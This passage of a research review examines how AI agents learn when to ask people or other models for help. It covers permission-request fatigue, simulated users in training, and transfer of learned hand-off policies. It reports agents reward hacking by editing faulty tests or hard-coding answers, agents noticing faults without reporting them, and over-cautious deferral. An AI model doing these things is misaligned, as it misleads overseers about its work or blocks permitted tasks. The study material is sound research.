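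Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But records of ordinary use suggest a similar habit, since users approve 97% of individual permission requests. They reject far more of the plans that the agent presents for approval (39%). Plans may need changing more often, but people may also pay more attention to an occasional request about something they understand.

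Many permission requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

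Approvals are therefore a poor measure of whether a request was necessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. An agent that learned from such approvals would conclude that its plans were good and that it could ask less often. The study suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. These would focus more of the person's attention on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

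### Simulated people in training

Reinforcement learning needs far more answers than people can give, so developers often have a language model play the person. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that simulated users are now part of training as well as testing. If they respond differently from real people, the agent learns the wrong value for a request to a person.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. Each simulator was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, ratings and results matched the people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models built specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and more capable general models were not reliably better.

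The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, seldom showed real uncertainty, and changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the agent too generously.

These differences could distort a hand-off reward in either direction. A simulator that answers every question promptly and fully makes asking seem more useful than it is, which encourages the agent to defer too often. A simulator that includes every detail in its first message gives the agent little practice at noticing what is missing, so the agent may ask too little when working with a real person.

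Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulators overstated the agent's success rate on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate at simulating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

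Existing checks may not catch a biased simulator. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user gave one agent more favorable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three sets of checks detected it. A trainer who used such feedback as a reward could teach an agent to hand off in whatever way the simulator's bias favored.

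## Does a learned hand-off carry over to new tasks and new helpers?

An agent can learn to make good hand-offs by learning to judge its own chance of success, p, and the receiver's, q. It can also learn cues that happen to work on the training tasks, such as searching whenever a question mentions a film. Both approaches can earn the same reward in training, and their results differ only when the tasks or the receivers change.

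### New tasks

Elfeki and colleagues, who reward a model for asking about missing details, trained one copy of Qwen3 32B only on database tasks and another only on coding tasks, then tested each on the other kind. Ask-F1 rose for both copies, though by less than when the training and test tasks were the same kind. They conclude that the model learned to notice uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than rules specific to databases or code.

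However, both kinds of task use the same ask_human tool, and every task in both has missing details. A model that had only learned to ask more often, and about one detail at a time, would also have improved on both.

Gul and colleagues ran a more informative test because theirs included questions the model could answer alone. They compared questions the untrained model had got wrong in all ten tries with questions it had got right in all ten. If a model's abstentions reflect its limits, it should abstain much more often on the first group. As before, they removed the search tool and counted each attempted search as an abstention.

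When tested on Natural Questions, a model trained on HotPotQA with the mild discount for searching and no warm start abstained on 99% of the questions it had always got wrong, but also on 91% of those it had always got right. The model with the strict discount and a warm start abstained on 80% and 28%, a gap of 52 points. The table gives this gap for each combination of training and test questions. The last column is for a model that Gul and colleagues trained directly to abstain, after checking which training questions it could answer.

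| Trained on | Tested on | Mild discount, no warm start | Strict discount, warm start | Trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | HotPotQA | 41 | 60 | 74 |
| HotPotQA | Natural Questions | 8 | 52 | 68 |
| HotPotQA | TriviaQA | 7 | 52 | 66 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 0 | 66 | 72 |
| Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 0 | 41 | 48 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 0 | 61 | 71 |
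| 2Wiki | HotPotQA | 14 | 17 | 23 |
| 2Wiki | Natural Questions | 30 | 0 | 29 |
| 2Wiki | TriviaQA | 33 | 19 | 29 |

When trained on HotPotQA or Natural Questions, the strict-discount model learned something about its own knowledge that carried over to other questions, but this didn't happen when it was trained on 2Wiki. After 2Wiki training, it abstained on about 40% of Natural Questions whether or not it knew the answer. Gul and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts specific to 2Wiki, whose questions are highly artificial. It may also have had too little practice at recognizing what it knew, since the untrained model reliably answered fewer than 1% of the 2Wiki questions, compared with 11% of Natural Questions.

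With the search tool switched back on, poor judgment about when to search leads more to unnecessary searches than to wrong answers. The HotPotQA model with the mild discount answered 54.4% of Natural Questions correctly, against 51.2% for the more selective one. Gul and colleagues argue that searching is the better default on unfamiliar questions. That is reasonable when the helper is a cheap search tool, but a human helper would quickly tire of so many requests.

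Learning what to ask seems to carry over more easily than learning when to ask. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write search queries for questions that need several facts. At a given point in a task, they sampled eight possible queries, continued the task from each, and trained the model to prefer those that led to more of the required evidence. They then used the model, without further training, in a customer-service agent serving a simulated customer. Success on retail tasks more than doubled, and the agent asked fewer questions.

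In one task, a customer wants to change a pair of boots to size 8 but doesn't remember the order number or the account's email address. The untrained model asked for these sixteen times and never changed the order. The trained model found the account from the customer's name and ZIP code, then the order, then the right boots. But it was worse at learning when to stop. On one of its three original question sets, it made three queries on average, compared with the untrained model's six, and found slightly less of the evidence.

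*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that learned when to carry out a request, ask a person first or refuse. It was trained on eight software services and tested on a ninth, the email server Mailu, which has risks the training services lacked, such as forwarding mail to an outside domain. On Mailu, the model made the right choice 85.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 76.3% for GPT-5.5. Neither of these larger models had the training. GPT-5.5 erred by being too cautious, and Claude by being too ready to act.

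### New receivers

An agent that always trains with the same receivers and the same penalties for handing off has no reason to consider either. Suppose its own chance of success is 0.6, the receiver's is 0.9, and the penalty is always 0.2. Handing off earns 0.7 on average, whether the agent weighs the penalty or calls that receiver out of habit. If the penalty is instead 0.2 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half, always handing off earns 0.55 and always attempting the task earns 0.6. Handing off only when the penalty is 0.2 earns 0.65, so training now favors an agent that takes the penalty into account.

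Varying the list of receivers works the same way, since a habit of sending all mathematics to one model fails when that model is missing. Su and colleagues gave each training task a random subset of tools and varied the prices. The agent also saw a description of each model it could call, written by a language model that had read the receiver's attempts at ten tasks. An operator can therefore add a new receiver after a short trial. But ten tasks give only a rough idea of q. A receiver that succeeds 70% of the time will get at least nine right in about 15% of such trials.

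Qian and colleagues, who also varied the receivers and prices in training, later added models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B to their router's list. On four sets of problems, the trained router's accuracy held steady or rose, while an untrained router, GPT-5-nano, held steady or became less accurate. The trained router also spent more. The new models were mostly weak at mathematics, the main subject of the test, so a router that judged receivers on their merits should have changed its choices little, but the trained router turned to stronger and more expensive models. Qian and colleagues warn that routers may behave unpredictably when the available models change.

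Su and colleagues made a bigger change. They replaced the models their orchestrator could call, including GPT-5, with others such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and kept the basic tools. Each cell gives the result with the original models, then with the new ones. Costs are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
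| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1%, 22.0% | 76.3%, 73.8% | 80.2%, 48.8% | 9.2, 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6%, 12.6% | 68.9%, 34.9% | 72.3%, 38.3% | 27.6, 37.9 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 21.2%, 16.4% | 57.5%, 54.8% | 62.3%, 44.8% | 17.8, 81.3 |

The trained orchestrator lost a lot of accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, and its cost nearly quadrupled. But the untrained orchestrators also did worse, so much of the loss probably came from weaker and more expensive receivers. Its lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, grew on all three benchmarks, which suggests that its skill at choosing receivers did carry over. (One of the "unseen" models, Gemma 3 27B, also appears in the list of training tools.)

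With new prices for the original models, Orchestrator-8B's scores stayed within half a point of the earlier ones, and its cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. This was an easy test because the prices had hardly changed. The untrained orchestrators' costs fell by less than a tenth under the new prices.

To measure what an agent loses by not having trained with its current receivers, researchers need to compare it with one that has. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports such a comparison. Its router averaged 59.3% with the original models and 54.0% after the researchers replaced the three it used most. A router trained on the new list averaged 60.6%, which is 6.6 points higher than the old router scored with the same models. The old router called the new models on 98% of questions, about as often as the retrained router did, so it lost these points because of how it used them, not because it ignored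 them.

A router can also come to rely on familiar brand names, which leaves it little basis for judging a new company's model. The router in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) normally chooses among receivers without seeing their brands. Revealing the brands raised accuracy by less than one point in each subject area, but it raised the average cost per question from $0.16 to $0.82.

*EvoRouter* (2026) tested new tasks and new helpers together. The researchers kept the router fixed and replaced the models, the ways they could collaborate and the skills they could use, all at once. The router still beat a rival, MasRouter, by 3.9 points on familiar kinds of task and 7.5 on unfamiliar ones, while using less computation. This comparison doesn't measure how much retraining the router would have improved its results.

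### When a learned threshold goes out of date

A hand-off policy can also become outdated even if the tasks and receivers keep the same names. Suppose an agent learned its policy when the receiver's chance of success was 0.8 and the penalty for handing off was 0.2, so the hand-off threshold was 0.6. The table shows how much reward the agent loses by keeping that policy after each of three changes.

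| Change | New threshold | What the agent still does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver improves from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.75 | Attempts a task with p = 0.65 | 0.10 |
| The price rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | Hands off a task with p = 0.55 | 0.15 |
| The agent improves from 0.55 to 0.75 on some kind of task | 0.6 | Hands off that kind of task | 0.15 |

The first change leads to under-deferral and the other two to over-deferral. In the third, the threshold is still correct, but the agent's estimate of its own ability is out of date. This can happen when a developer gives a coding agent better tools without retraining it on when to hand off tasks.

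Regular retraining can correct all three. At the end of each day, the household robot in *PACT* updates its policy for asking questions. These updates work only if the robot occasionally asks even when its policy is not to, because otherwise it cannot discover that its owner's answers have become more useful.

Stating the price in the prompt is quicker, but it corrects only for the second change. An updated description of the receiver can help with the first. The operator can handle both by setting either a stated confidence target or a fixed rule outside the agent to the new threshold. The agent can't learn from any of these methods that it has improved, so the third change also calls for a fresh sample of graded answers to correct its confidence.

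### A way to report broken tasks

Changing an agent's surroundings, without any training, can also affect whether it hands off a problem. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others contained wrong answers. An agent could pass by reward hacking, which here meant editing the tests or writing in the expected answers instead of computing them.

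Gomez varied two things: an escalation channel, which is a tool for reporting the problem to a human reviewer, and a written policy against reward hacking. Eight models from five companies, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each problem five times under each of the four conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report |
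|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking entirely. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did it in 24.4% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 17.8%. The share of problems solved barely changed, from 50.6% to 52.5%, so the agents were not simply giving up. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault.

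The policy alone achieved about three quarters of the total reduction in reward hacking. The channel's more distinctive benefit was the reports, since agents rarely used their submitted answers to mention a fault, though they could always have done so. Across all the runs, including a further condition with only a one-sentence instruction, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of cases, and in their answers in 11.8%. Like Claude Opus 4.6 in Elfeki and colleagues' benchmark, they often noticed a problem without telling anyone.

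Gomez did not train any of the models, so this experiment tests the effect of a reporting channel and instructions to use it, not of a trained reward. The instructions strongly favored reporting. They described it as "always preferable to gaming the tests", and the combined condition added that escalating did not count as failing the task. A neutrally described channel might have less effect. The tool returned only a standard receipt, and no reviewer answered during the run. The experiment also used only nine problems, all from one programming benchmark, so the results may not hold for other kinds of fault.

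Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The training would also need to include sound tasks. Otherwise, an agent could learn to report every difficult task as broken, which would be another form of over-deferral.

### Long tasks, real people and costly errors

There appears to be no published test in which an agent learns to hand off on one kind of task and then works for days on another, handing off to real people, with serious consequences for mistakes. In the transfer tests above, the receivers were search tools, other models or simulated people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closer to real helpers, with a robot that learns from recorded data when to ask a human operator to intervene. Its model of the problem includes the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress.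 Such a policy could in principle adjust to a new operator.

Long tasks are harder because they involve many decisions. An agent that makes each decision correctly 95% of the time will get all of 50 independent decisions right in only about 8% of tasks. Slightly worse judgment on unfamiliar work could therefore lead to at least one mistake in most long tasks, even though it would hardly matter for a single question.

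When errors are costly, an agent must judge its chance of success much more finely than these experiments measure. If an error costs a hundred times as much as a person's time and the person is always right, the threshold is 0.99, so the agent should hand off a task it has a 97% chance of completing. If it kept a hundred such tasks, it would make about three errors, compared with one for an agent that is right 99% of the time, and chance could easily hide that difference. Checking the agent's judgment on a new kind of work would take many hundreds of graded tasks, and with real people and real losses, each would be expensive.
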